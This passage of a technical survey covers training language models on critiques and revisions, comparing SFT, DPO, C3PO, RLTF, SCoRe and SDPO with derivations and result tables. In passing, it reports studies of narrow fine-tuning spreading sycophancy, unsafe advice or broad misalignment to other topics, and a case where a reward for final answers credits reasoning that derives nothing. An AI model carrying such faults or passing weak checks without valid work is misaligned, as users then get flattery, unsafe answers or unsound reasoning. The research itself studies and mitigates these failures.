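The adherence score compares the trained model's answer to an in-scope prompt with the original model's answer. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the trained model's answer follows the feedback much better. Simple rules scored the answers for 14 pieces of feedback, and GPT-4 scored the rest. The score for unwanted change uses the same comparison on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts but ignores the sign, so a shift in either direction counts. Standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.05.

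| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt, no training | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning about scope first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| SFT on revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| SFT on revisions and unchanged answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on originals and revisions | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| DPO and unchanged answers (C3PO) | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Stephan and colleagues call the third row supervised context distillation. A model answers with extra text in its prompt, in this case the feedback, and SFT then trains it to give the same answers without that text.

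The last four rows separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. Without the unchanged answers, DPO does worse than SFT in both columns. Adding them to SFT halves the unwanted change but lowers adherence by about 0.10, while adding them to DPO cuts the unwanted change by more than two thirds and raises adherence by 0.24. With the unchanged answers included, DPO's adherence is 0.20 higher than SFT's, and the difference in unwanted change is within the noise. So most of the protection against overgeneralization comes from the unchanged answers, and once they are included, the revisions are more effective with DPO than with SFT.

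Training on *unrelated* answers surprisingly makes a model follow feedback better, and samples in the paper suggest this may be partly because it keeps the model's writing coherent. One piece of feedback asks for a question-and-answer format in a clinic's brochures. When the prompt was instead about how to develop a chatbot for health insurance, the original model and the C3PO model both gave numbered steps. The DPO model wrote questions and answers, and soon fell into a loop about how the chatbot "handles" user experience, user engagement, user retention and so on. DPO seems to have damaged the model's writing in general, much as in the experiments on user edits, where it produced drafts that didn't stop. If the SFT terms helped by limiting this damage, some of C3PO's gain in adherence has little to do with scope. A control that combined DPO with only the SFT term on unrelated answers would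 help to separate the effects of coherence and scope. Stephan and colleagues report that both SFT weights had to be above zero, but they give no scores for versions with either weight set to zero.

The weight given to the unchanged answers probably doesn't fully explain SFT's lower score. Reducing that weight would move the model back towards plain SFT, which scored only 0.470. More passes over the data didn't reliably help either.

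The scores measure whether an answer follows the feedback better than before, but not whether the answer is good. The lowest unwanted-change score a model could realistically get is also unknown. Two samples from the same model can differ in tone, so even an untrained model compared with itself might score above zero, and the gap between 0.133 and 0.150 may be mostly judge noise. The test prompts came from the same GPT-4 categories as the training prompts, so they presumably miss some boundaries that real users would find.

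Users usually have more than one request. For ten pairs of feedback, the researchers trained a separate set of LoRA parameters on each piece and added the two sets together. The combined model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as the separate models followed one, with no more unwanted change. Ten pairs are little evidence of how well this would work for a user who has accumulated fifty preferences, some of which conflict.

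### When DPO and SFT aim at the same distribution

*RLVF* also contains a theoretical result that ties the two training routes together. Suppose one policy, $\pi^-$, writes all the rejected answers and another, $\pi^+$, writes all the preferred ones, and that the two write independently. (A policy is a distribution over answers to a given prompt.) If someone shows us answers $y$ and $y'$ without the labels, the probability that $y$ is the preferred one follows from Bayes' rule:

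$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{\pi^+(y)\,\pi^-(y')}{\pi^+(y)\,\pi^-(y') + \pi^+(y')\,\pi^-(y)}$$

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite order gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = \frac{\pi^+(y)/\pi^-(y)}{\pi^+(y')/\pi^-(y')}$$

The logarithm of the odds is a difference between two scores, one per answer, and each score is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$. DPO also models the log-odds as a difference between scores, namely $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each answer. With enough data its loss is lowest when the two kinds of score agree up to a constant. Solving for the trained model gives

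$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y)}{\pi^-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In C3PO, the reference model is the model that generated the original responses, so $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi^-$. At $\beta = 1$, the two $\pi^-$ factors cancel and the optimum is $\pi^+$, the distribution of revisions, which is also the optimum of SFT on the revisions. With a smaller $\beta$, DPO moves the model beyond the revisions, amplifying whatever distinguishes them from the originals.

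This happens quickly in the Apollo example. The original model gives the flawed answer a probability of 0.60, the corrected answer 0.05, and all other answers, treated here as one, 0.35. Suppose revision changes these to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The ratios $\pi^+/\pi^-$ are then about 0.17, 12 and 0.86. For $\beta = 0.5$, we square the ratios to get 0.028, 144 and 0.73, then multiply by the original probabilities to get 0.017, 7.2 and 0.26. The corrected answer's share of the total is about 96%.

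| $\beta$ | Flawed answer | Corrected answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 1 (same as SFT) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.963 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

C3PO used $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratios to the tenth power. One pass over the data probably falls well short of this optimum. The researchers' trials with other values only partly fit the formula. Values above 0.1 reduced adherence, as the formula predicts, but so did 0.05, which also increased overgeneralization.

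Overshooting is useful when the revisions change only the fault, but DPO also exaggerates incidental changes, as it did with the bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

Running SFT on the preferred answers before DPO changes the reference model. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses this arrangement, in which the preferred answers come from the reference model itself. In the formula above, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ becomes $\pi^+$, so even $\beta = 1$ overshoots. With the Apollo numbers, the optimum is the 96% row, because multiplying $\pi^+$ by $\pi^+/\pi^-$ gives the same product as multiplying $\pi^-$ by that ratio squared. SFT followed by DPO at $\beta = 1$ therefore has the same optimal distribution as DPO alone at $\beta = 0.5$.

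### A revision depends on its original

The derivation multiplies $\pi^+(y)$ by $\pi^-(y')$, which is correct only if the two answers are independent. Stephan and colleagues' numerical check, with 100 possible answers and 100 million pairs, also draws them independently. But C3PO itself doesn't. Its reviser reads the original and changes it, so the pair has probability $\pi^-(y')\,\rho(y \mid y')$, where $\rho$ is the reviser. The odds become

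$$\frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = \frac{\pi^-(y')\,\rho(y \mid y')}{\pi^-(y)\,\rho(y' \mid y)}$$

and in general these don't reduce to a difference between two scores.

For example, suppose the reviser corrects five sixths of the flawed answers, turns one seventh of the other answers into the corrected one, and leaves the rest unchanged. The revisions then have the same probabilities as before, 0.10 for the flawed answer, 0.60 for the corrected one and 0.30 for the others. If the two answers in each pair were independent, the flawed answer would be preferred to the corrected one with probability 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the corrected answer would be preferred to the flawed one with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. There would be one reversed pair for every 72 in the usual order, which would stop DPO from widening the scaled margin beyond log 72, or about 4.3.

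Factual corrections always replace the flawed answer with the corrected one, so the real data contain no such reversals. DPO then pushes the corrected answer's probability towards 1 at any $\beta$, while the SFT targets are still 0.60 for the corrected answer and 0.10 for the flawed one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified this weakness in DPO. The equivalence between the two losses at $\beta = 1$ therefore doesn't hold for the one-way corrections that critiques usually produce.

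A different form of the result holds if revisions run in both directions at rates that satisfy the balance equation Misra and colleagues assumed for user edits. Under that equation, the ratio $\rho(y \mid y')/\rho(y' \mid y)$ equals the ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the user's ideal model. Substituting this into the odds replaces $\pi^+$ with the ideal model. DPO at $\beta = 1$ would then recover the ideal model, while SFT would recover only the partly edited texts. This agrees with their finding of an error floor for SFT but not for DPO.

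Independence does hold for one of the datasets in the CLAIR experiments, where GPT-4-turbo answered from scratch without seeing Llama's answer. The formula implies that DPO with $\beta$ below 1 will push Llama beyond GPT-4-turbo in every way the two differ, including style. DPO did badly on that dataset. The formula doesn't establish why, but it makes it more plausible that style was the cause.

### Confining a habit to one setting

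In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that gentler training can limit overgeneralization without also weakening what the model learns on the training topic. They ran SFT on answers with a deliberate fault, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the fault appeared on the training topic and on other topics. After a probit transformation of the rates, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the results for five models fell close to a single line for each pair of topics. Changing the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the penalty on large parameters mostly moved a model along that line. When the fault appeared less on other topics, it was mostly because the model had learned less of it on the training topic.

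The choice of layers did change the slope for unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself questions. The slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery, appeared about as often on new topics as on the training topic, whichever layers training changed. Feedback on tone may be closer to the sycophancy case, though none of these experiments used critiques.

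OpenAI rewarded playful language for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, and ChatGPT then began mentioning goblins and gremlins in conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy setting.

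In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced a simple version of this with SFT. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", then tested it under that prompt and many others. In a second version, they mixed in answers that the original model had given without a system prompt.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
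|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| SFT with the model's earlier answers mixed in | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| SFT with a penalty on drift without a system prompt | 61.0% | 4.5% |

Here SFT with unchanged answers kept the habit to its intended setting without weakening it there. In *RLVF*, the same combination reduced SFT's adherence by about a fifth. The difference is probably that a system prompt is a fixed string that marks the setting exactly, while a model has to infer from the wording of each request whether a text is to Maddie or someone else. A preference loss may therefore be unnecessary when a developer can label the setting explicitly.

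The method in the third row penalises any change in the model's next-token probabilities, which is a stricter constraint than imitating sampled answers. Stephan and colleagues tried a similar penalty on out-of-scope prompts, and it substantially reduced adherence in scope. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) found that a drift penalty stopped narrow training from making a model broadly harmful, but also kept it from learning a harmless task that required unfamiliar behaviour. That penalty applied to the training examples themselves, so it opposed the change that SFT was making, whereas Zhao and colleagues applied theirs only where the model was supposed to stay the same.

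Mixing in other data worked better for Kaczér and colleagues, but random examples from a general dataset made answers less coherent. The best results came from examples that were much more predictable to a well-behaved model than to a misbehaving one, with refusals removed. Near-scope prompts similarly concentrate the extra data where the unwanted behaviour is most likely to appear.

### Leaving the feedback in the prompt

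In Stephan and colleagues' comparison, putting the feedback in the prompt produced the highest adherence, but also about as much unwanted change as DPO. Assistants with a memory now work this way, inserting a user's stored preferences into each conversation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold back preferences that don't suit the occasion, such as emojis in a message to a financial adviser. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have ignored and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%, although every model tested could recall all the preferences correctly. Instructing the models to be selective cut these rates to 22% and 13% respectively, with little drop in their use of appropriate preferences.

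The main difficulty seems to be leaving out a preference that doesn't apply, rather than recognising that it doesn't. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, asked Gemma 4 31B only to label each preference in that test as one to apply or suppress. It correctly labelled 99% of those it should suppress. When the same model wrote the message, a judge scored the presence of the preferences it should have suppressed at 9.4 out of 10. Just telling models that an answer would be required made them more likely to apply preferences, though they largely kept their ability to tell the two kinds apart. Subtracting a constant from the score for "apply" removed much of the problem.

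Context distillation copies whatever the prompted model does, including applying a preference where it doesn't belong. If a developer collected answers to all kinds of request with the feedback in the prompt, SFT would teach the model the same mistake. Stephan and colleagues avoided this by revising only in-scope answers. Jang and colleagues' result suggests that a model could itself sort requests by whether the feedback applies, in a separate step before answering. This hasn't been tested as a way to produce training data, and *BenchPreS* leaves out borderline cases, where sorting would be hardest.

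In newer forms of distillation, the model writes its own answers and a copy that can see the extra text supervises them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that this works better than the older supervised form, both on the trained tasks and on others. But a higher score doesn't prove that the model absorbed the text. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), generic instructions such as "be decisive" sometimes helped more than correct solutions to the problems. Feedback about emojis is easier to check, because a reader can see whether they are gone from emails to the boss and still there in messages to friends.

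## Second attempts as demonstrations in reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments so far, researchers collected their revisions once and then trained on them. But a model changes during training, so critiques of its old answers gradually stop matching its current mistakes. Reinforcement learning keeps the data current by sampling new answers throughout training and giving each one a numerical reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't indicate what went wrong. Several recent methods use a critique to supply that information. The model reads a critique of its answer, tries again, and trains on the second attempt as a demonstration of what it should have written first.

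### Comparing each answer with its group

Many of these methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Luo and colleagues compared with hindsight relabelling. For each prompt, GRPO samples $N$ answers and turns their rewards $r_i$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. (Some versions skip the division by $s$.) If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

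$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

which raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. An SFT step has the same form, with a weight of 1 on every target. GRPO also limits how far one batch can push the probability of any token.

The baseline is the number subtracted from the reward, here the group mean. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail all eight attempts more than 99% of the time, and it learns nothing from those groups.

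### A critique between two attempts

Song and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). The model answers a prompt $x$ with a first attempt $y$, and a critic writes a critique. The same model then writes a second attempt $y'$ in response to a longer prompt $x'$, which combines $x$, $y$ and the critique. Critiques are available only during training, so the aim is to improve the first attempt.

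The learner was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. In one example, the learner was asked to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles and answered that the task was "infeasible". The critique pointed out that the learner could move down from the second cell, and the second attempt gave a correct path.

The obvious way to train on such exchanges is to apply GRPO to both attempts and add up their rewards. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, this raised second-attempt accuracy from 12% to 64%. First-attempt accuracy reached only 35%, slightly below the 37% from GRPO without any critiques. The update for a second attempt raises $\pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$, the probability of that attempt with the critique in the prompt. So the model can earn more reward by getting better at using critiques, even if its first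 attempts don't improve.

This failure didn't occur on Binary Matrix, where the model must compute distances to the nearest zero in a grid. Training on both attempts brought first attempts to 95%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO. Song and colleagues don't explain the exception.

Their main method instead trains the model to produce the second attempt from the original prompt alone, as ILF does with revisions. The learner acts as a self-teacher, and the update is

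$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x)$$

together with a small amount of ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. This leaves two choices: which baseline to use in $A_i$, and whether to correct for the fact that the model wrote $y'$ after reading a critique.

### Choosing a baseline

The standard choice would subtract the mean reward of the second attempts. But good critiques make most second attempts succeed, and then the rewards are often all equal. With success probability $p$, a group of $N$ has no effect with probability

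$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

With eight attempts per group and a 95% success rate, all eight attempts succeed in about 66% of groups. These groups would give no update, at the stage when the self-teacher is most reliable.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward of the first attempts. The table shows the weight each second attempt gets if two of the eight first attempts were correct. The table includes SFT on correct second attempts (also called rejection sampling), which has no baseline.

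| Rule | Correct, if 6 of 8 succeed | Wrong, if 6 of 8 succeed | Correct, if all 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct second attempts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract the second attempts' mean | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Subtract the first attempts' mean | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

When the baseline is the mean reward of the first attempts, the weight on a correct second attempt shrinks as the model improves, falling to 0.125 once seven of eight first attempts are correct. The model therefore stops imitating its revisions on problems it can already solve, whereas SFT keeps giving them full weight.

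Song and colleagues decided against subtracting the reward of the particular first attempt that the critique addressed, because this would usually make the updates noisier. It would also ignore every correct second attempt that followed a correct first one.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts both attempts in the same GRPO group. If two of eight first attempts and all eight second attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.625, so training makes the failed first attempts less likely and the second attempts more likely. This is about as close as GRPO comes to a preference pair. On ten tasks that involve imitating or understanding people, the method averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO, although it did slightly worse on two of them. The method also trains the model separately on using feedback, which may account for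 part of the gain.

### Correcting for the missing critique

Second attempts come from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')$, but the update concerns $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$. Importance weighting is the exact correction for this distribution mismatch. It multiplies each update by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x')} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x', y'_{<t})}$$

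Song and colleagues show that, with these weights, the average update equals that of ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts. The Apollo example suggests that this is a drawback, because exact weighting cancels, on average, the help the critique gave. Suppose the critique about Collins raises the revision's probability from 0.05 to 0.80. The weight is then 0.05/0.80, or 0.0625. About 80 of 100 second attempts will be the revision, and with this weight they count as five, the number expected in 100 first attempts.

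Long answers make the weights unusable in practice. If each token is 2% less likely without the critique, the weight for 500 tokens is $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004. Nearly every sample then has almost no effect on the update, and a rare one with a huge weight can dominate it. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, Song and colleagues measured an average log-ratio of 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, which is a probability ratio of about $10^{62}$.

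They tried two ways of capping the ratios, and training remained unstable. In the end they dropped the correction and accepted a biased update in exchange for less noise. On the Apollo numbers, the bias is also what lets the model learn from the critique faster than it would from its own lucky guesses. (The paper's proof that the first-attempt baseline adds no bias assumes exact weights, so it doesn't cover the final algorithm.)

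The drawback is that training no longer discounts text that makes sense only after a critique. If a second attempt opened with "You're right, Collins stayed in orbit", the model would be trained to say this to a user who had said nothing about Collins. For the second attempt, RLTF therefore prompts the model to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique or its earlier answer.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) take a middle course in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They add a successful revision to a group only when nearly all the first attempts have failed. They then pass each token's ratio $u$, its probability without the feedback divided by its probability with it, through $u/(u + 0.1)$. In the resulting gradient, a token that is ten times less likely without the feedback has about three times the weight of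 a token whose probability is unchanged. Exact weighting instead gives most weight to what the model would have written anyway.

### SFT on successful revisions as a special case

If $A_i$ is simply the reward, 1 or 0, and there is no importance weighting, the update becomes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i r'_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x)$$

where $r'_i$ is the reward of the second attempt. This is SFT on the revisions that pass a check, as in the ILF experiments on code, except that the revisions are fresh. So ILF and RLTF differ in less than their names suggest. RLTF subtracts a baseline, which gives failed revisions a negative weight and lets the imitation fade as first attempts improve.

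In tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, adding SFT on correct second attempts to reinforcement learning did worse than RLTF, and even worse than the version that subtracts the second attempts' mean, although that version wastes many groups. Song and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, but they report the results only as curves.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which did not use critiques, found a similar ranking on factual recall. GRPO clearly beat SFT on given answers, SFT on the model's own correct answers, and DPO.

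### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method doesn't use the second attempt as a target for the original prompt. It applies GRPO to both attempts and adds a loss for predicting the critique:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

In critique prediction, the model receives the question, its own answer and a request for a critique, and learns to write what the critic wrote. Luo and colleagues' model did badly at mathematics after learning to write critiques. In RLTF, however, critique prediction is a side task with a weight of 0.2, and the rewards still train the model to solve problems.

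Critique prediction is meant to make every failed attempt informative. If a model succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate even the sign of one component of the reward gradient, whereas a critique is available after every attempt. The paper's theorem covers only an early phase in which the answers still come from the original model. It shows that critique prediction moves the network's internal representations in directions that rewards hardly affect, but it does not show that the answers improve.

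A model trained this way can also criticise its own answers when no critic is available. Self-criticism raised accuracy further on puzzles and mathematics, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Puzzles, mathematics and stories

The table shows scores for first attempts without any critique. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems, and the writing scores are out of ten.

| Test | No training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Second attempts as targets | Critique prediction |
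|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, after DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500, after DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, after DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
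| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The large gains are on puzzles. For each type of puzzle, one program generated 19,800 puzzles for training and 200 for testing, so the test measures how well the model learned that type. On MATH-500, training on second attempts beat GRPO by only 2 to 4 points. Song and colleagues say critiques help most when the test closely resembles the training data.

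The writing results are a better test of transfer. The model trained only on LitBench stories, yet it also improved on WritingBench, which includes business, legal and academic tasks. A method that rewrites the model's prompt without changing its parameters scored 8.25 on LitBench, above both forms of GRPO, but 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained model. Language models scored both tests, so some of the improvement may reflect their biases.

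Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a single sentence saying whether the answer was correct. RLTF then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, so the content of the critique matters as well as the chance to try again.

Some of that content is the solution itself. In the grid example, the critique listed every cell on a valid path. In another example, the learner added two numbers wrongly and the critique gave the correct sum, which was the final answer. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner. The experiments have no baseline that runs SFT on the critic's own solutions, so they don't show whether the learner benefits from revising its own attempt or just from a stronger model's answers. They also have no DPO baseline with the second attempt preferred to the first.

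Rewards for final answers are also a weak check on fidelity. In one Knights and Knaves example, the critique is that the first attempt assumed what it had to prove. The second attempt drops that assumption and discusses truth tables and contradictions at length without working through any. It then gives the correct solution "through process of elimination". With a reward of 1, this text becomes a demonstration even though it contains no valid derivation.

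### Corrections that don't fit the model's own mistakes

Google DeepMind's work on a method called SCoRe had already found the problem with SFT on corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to correct its own mistakes on a second attempt, without a critique. Gemini 1.5 Flash was bad at this. When it was asked to check its answers to MATH problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, mostly because it changed correct answers to wrong ones.

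Kumar and colleagues first tried SFT on pairs of wrong and correct answers sampled from the original model. After this training, the second attempt scored 1.8 points higher than the first, mainly because the model had become reluctant to change its first answer. During training it got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers, but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Their programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro shows the mismatch more clearly. After SFT, the model repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% before training, but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%. After SCoRe training, it repaired about as many of the other model's programs (60.6%), and revising its own raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

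SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such attempts raised accuracy on both the first and second, but the model learned to keep its first answer, so the second attempt was hardly any better than the first. No critique arrives between the attempts, so the easiest way to get the second one right is to get the first one right. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a correct one and an equal penalty for the opposite. On MATH, accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Replacing reinforcement learning with SFT in the later stage lowered second-attempt accuracy to 58.4%.

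SCoRe is designed to improve revision, so it provides less evidence about how to improve first answers. Reinforcement learning on single attempts gave slightly better first answers than SCoRe, at 61.8%.

### Weaker critics and stronger baselines

RLTF's advantage looks smaller in a later comparison in *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method provides a critique only if all eight attempts at a problem fail, and then lets the model try again up to twice. If only some of the new attempts succeed, it applies GRPO to the new attempts. If all succeed, GRPO has nothing to compare, so the method uses a preference-margin objective to favor the new answers over the earlier failures. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the critic.

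| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| SFT on the model's own answers and critique-based revisions | 33.6% | 53.1% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| RLTF with critique prediction | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

SFT on revisions did much worse than GRPO, which used no critiques. RLTF roughly matched GRPO, although Li and colleagues tested only critique prediction, not training on second attempts. The critic's strength also mattered. When the untrained Qwen3 4B served as its own critic, RLTF scored 59.7%, below GRPO, while MulFeRL still reached 65.6%.

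Removing the preference loss from MulFeRL lowered the 7B model's score from 78.7% to 76.1% on MATH-500 and from 24.0% to 19.7% on AIME 2024. Comparing successes with failures therefore seems to help here, though AIME has only 30 problems. MulFeRL also leaves the critique in the model's context when it trains on the new attempts. By Song and colleagues' account, this should do little to improve answers written without a critique. Li and colleagues place critiques in a fixed slot inside the model's reasoning. The slot is empty at test time, and using the same slot in training may help the learning carry over.

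SFT on revisions can still beat GRPO. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, trained Qwen3 4B on 6,000 examples that keep the failed attempt in the target. Each contains a first attempt, a sentence such as "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over", and a correct revision. Average accuracy on mathematics and programming was 57.6%, compared with 54.3% for SFT on the model's own correct answers and 53.1% for GRPO with a similar computing budget. The only feedback was whether the first attempt was right. But the model also learned to make and correct mistakes within one answer, which made its answers very long. (A further stage, which trains on token probabilities, shortened them.)

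Training on revisions also preserves a model's existing skills better than training on expert answers. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models on new tasks, such as telling the time from a clock face. When a model failed a task, it was shown an expert's answer and revised its own, and SFT used only the revisions that passed a check. Accuracy rose by 56.9 points on the new tasks and fell by 1.5 on older ones. With SFT on the expert answers, it rose by 52.9 points on the new tasks and fell by 16.6 on older ones.

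This depends on whether the model can revise its own answers. When the instructions left out the correct answer, models with 32 and 72 billion parameters corrected over 94% of their failures, but a model with 3 billion parameters corrected under 3%. For models that small, Zhang and colleagues had a stronger model edit the failed answer, which kept most of the advantage over SFT on expert answers.

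## Scoring the model's own answer in the light of feedback

The methods in the last section train the model on its second attempt. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), uses only the first. The model answers a question and receives feedback. With the feedback in its context, the same model then recalculates the probability of every token in its answer. A token that becomes much less likely probably marks a mistake, and training makes it less likely without the feedback too.

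### One answer, two sets of probabilities

The model plays two roles. As the student, it has only the question $x$. As the self-teacher, it also has the feedback $f$. The loss adds up how far apart the two are at each position of the student's answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Training treats the self-teacher's half as fixed. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore feedback.

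The gradient of this loss has the same form as the reinforcement learning updates in the last section. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but here each candidate token $v$ at each position gets its own:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the paper's example, a user asks for a short Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the list includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." On rescoring, most of the tokens keep roughly the same probability, and the disagreement falls on the end of the range. Suppose the probabilities right after `range(1, n` are as follows:

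| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| `)` | 0.03 | 0.85 | 3.34 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

Training lowers the score of the plus sign and raises that of the closing bracket, which would give the correct `range(1, n)`. The bracket has the larger advantage, but its update is only about three quarters as strong because the loss weights each token by the student's own probability. Training therefore barely raises the score of a correction that the student would almost never write.

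### Between imitation and preference

SDPO raises the probability of what the feedback recommends, as SFT on a revision does, and lowers the probability of what the feedback rules out, as a preference objective does. But it does both token by token, within the model's own answer.

In the Apollo example, the feedback "Collins stayed in orbit" should make "All" less likely and "Neil" more likely. Contrastive Unlikelihood Training, a precursor from 2023, could make "All" less likely but could not supply "Neil". SDPO also keeps scoring after the first mistake. Once the answer has begun "All three crew members", the self-teacher can still favour "flew to the Moon" over "walked on the surface". This gives the model practice in recovering from its own errors, which SFT on a revision does not.

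Rescoring also takes little compute, since a model can score all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. But skipping the rewrite leaves no repaired program to filter with unit tests, as there is in ILF, so if the self-teacher misinterprets the feedback, the student is trained on that misinterpretation.

### Programming problems

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. If another of the model's sampled answers to the same problem had passed, the self-teacher also received that answer. For comparison, the researchers had the initial self-teacher write new answers and ran SFT on the successful ones, a method close to ILF. The other columns show results on tests unrelated to the training.

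| Training | LiveCodeBench | Following instructions | Hard requests | Creative writing | Knowledge | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SFT on the self-teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SDPO beat SFT by 6.1 points, although SFT needed twice as many generated answers for the same number of steps. The difference most likely comes from scoring the student's own text. SFT used the initial self-teacher's answers, while SDPO's self-teacher normally improves during training, but that improvement can't explain the difference because SDPO also reached 48.8 with a frozen self-teacher.

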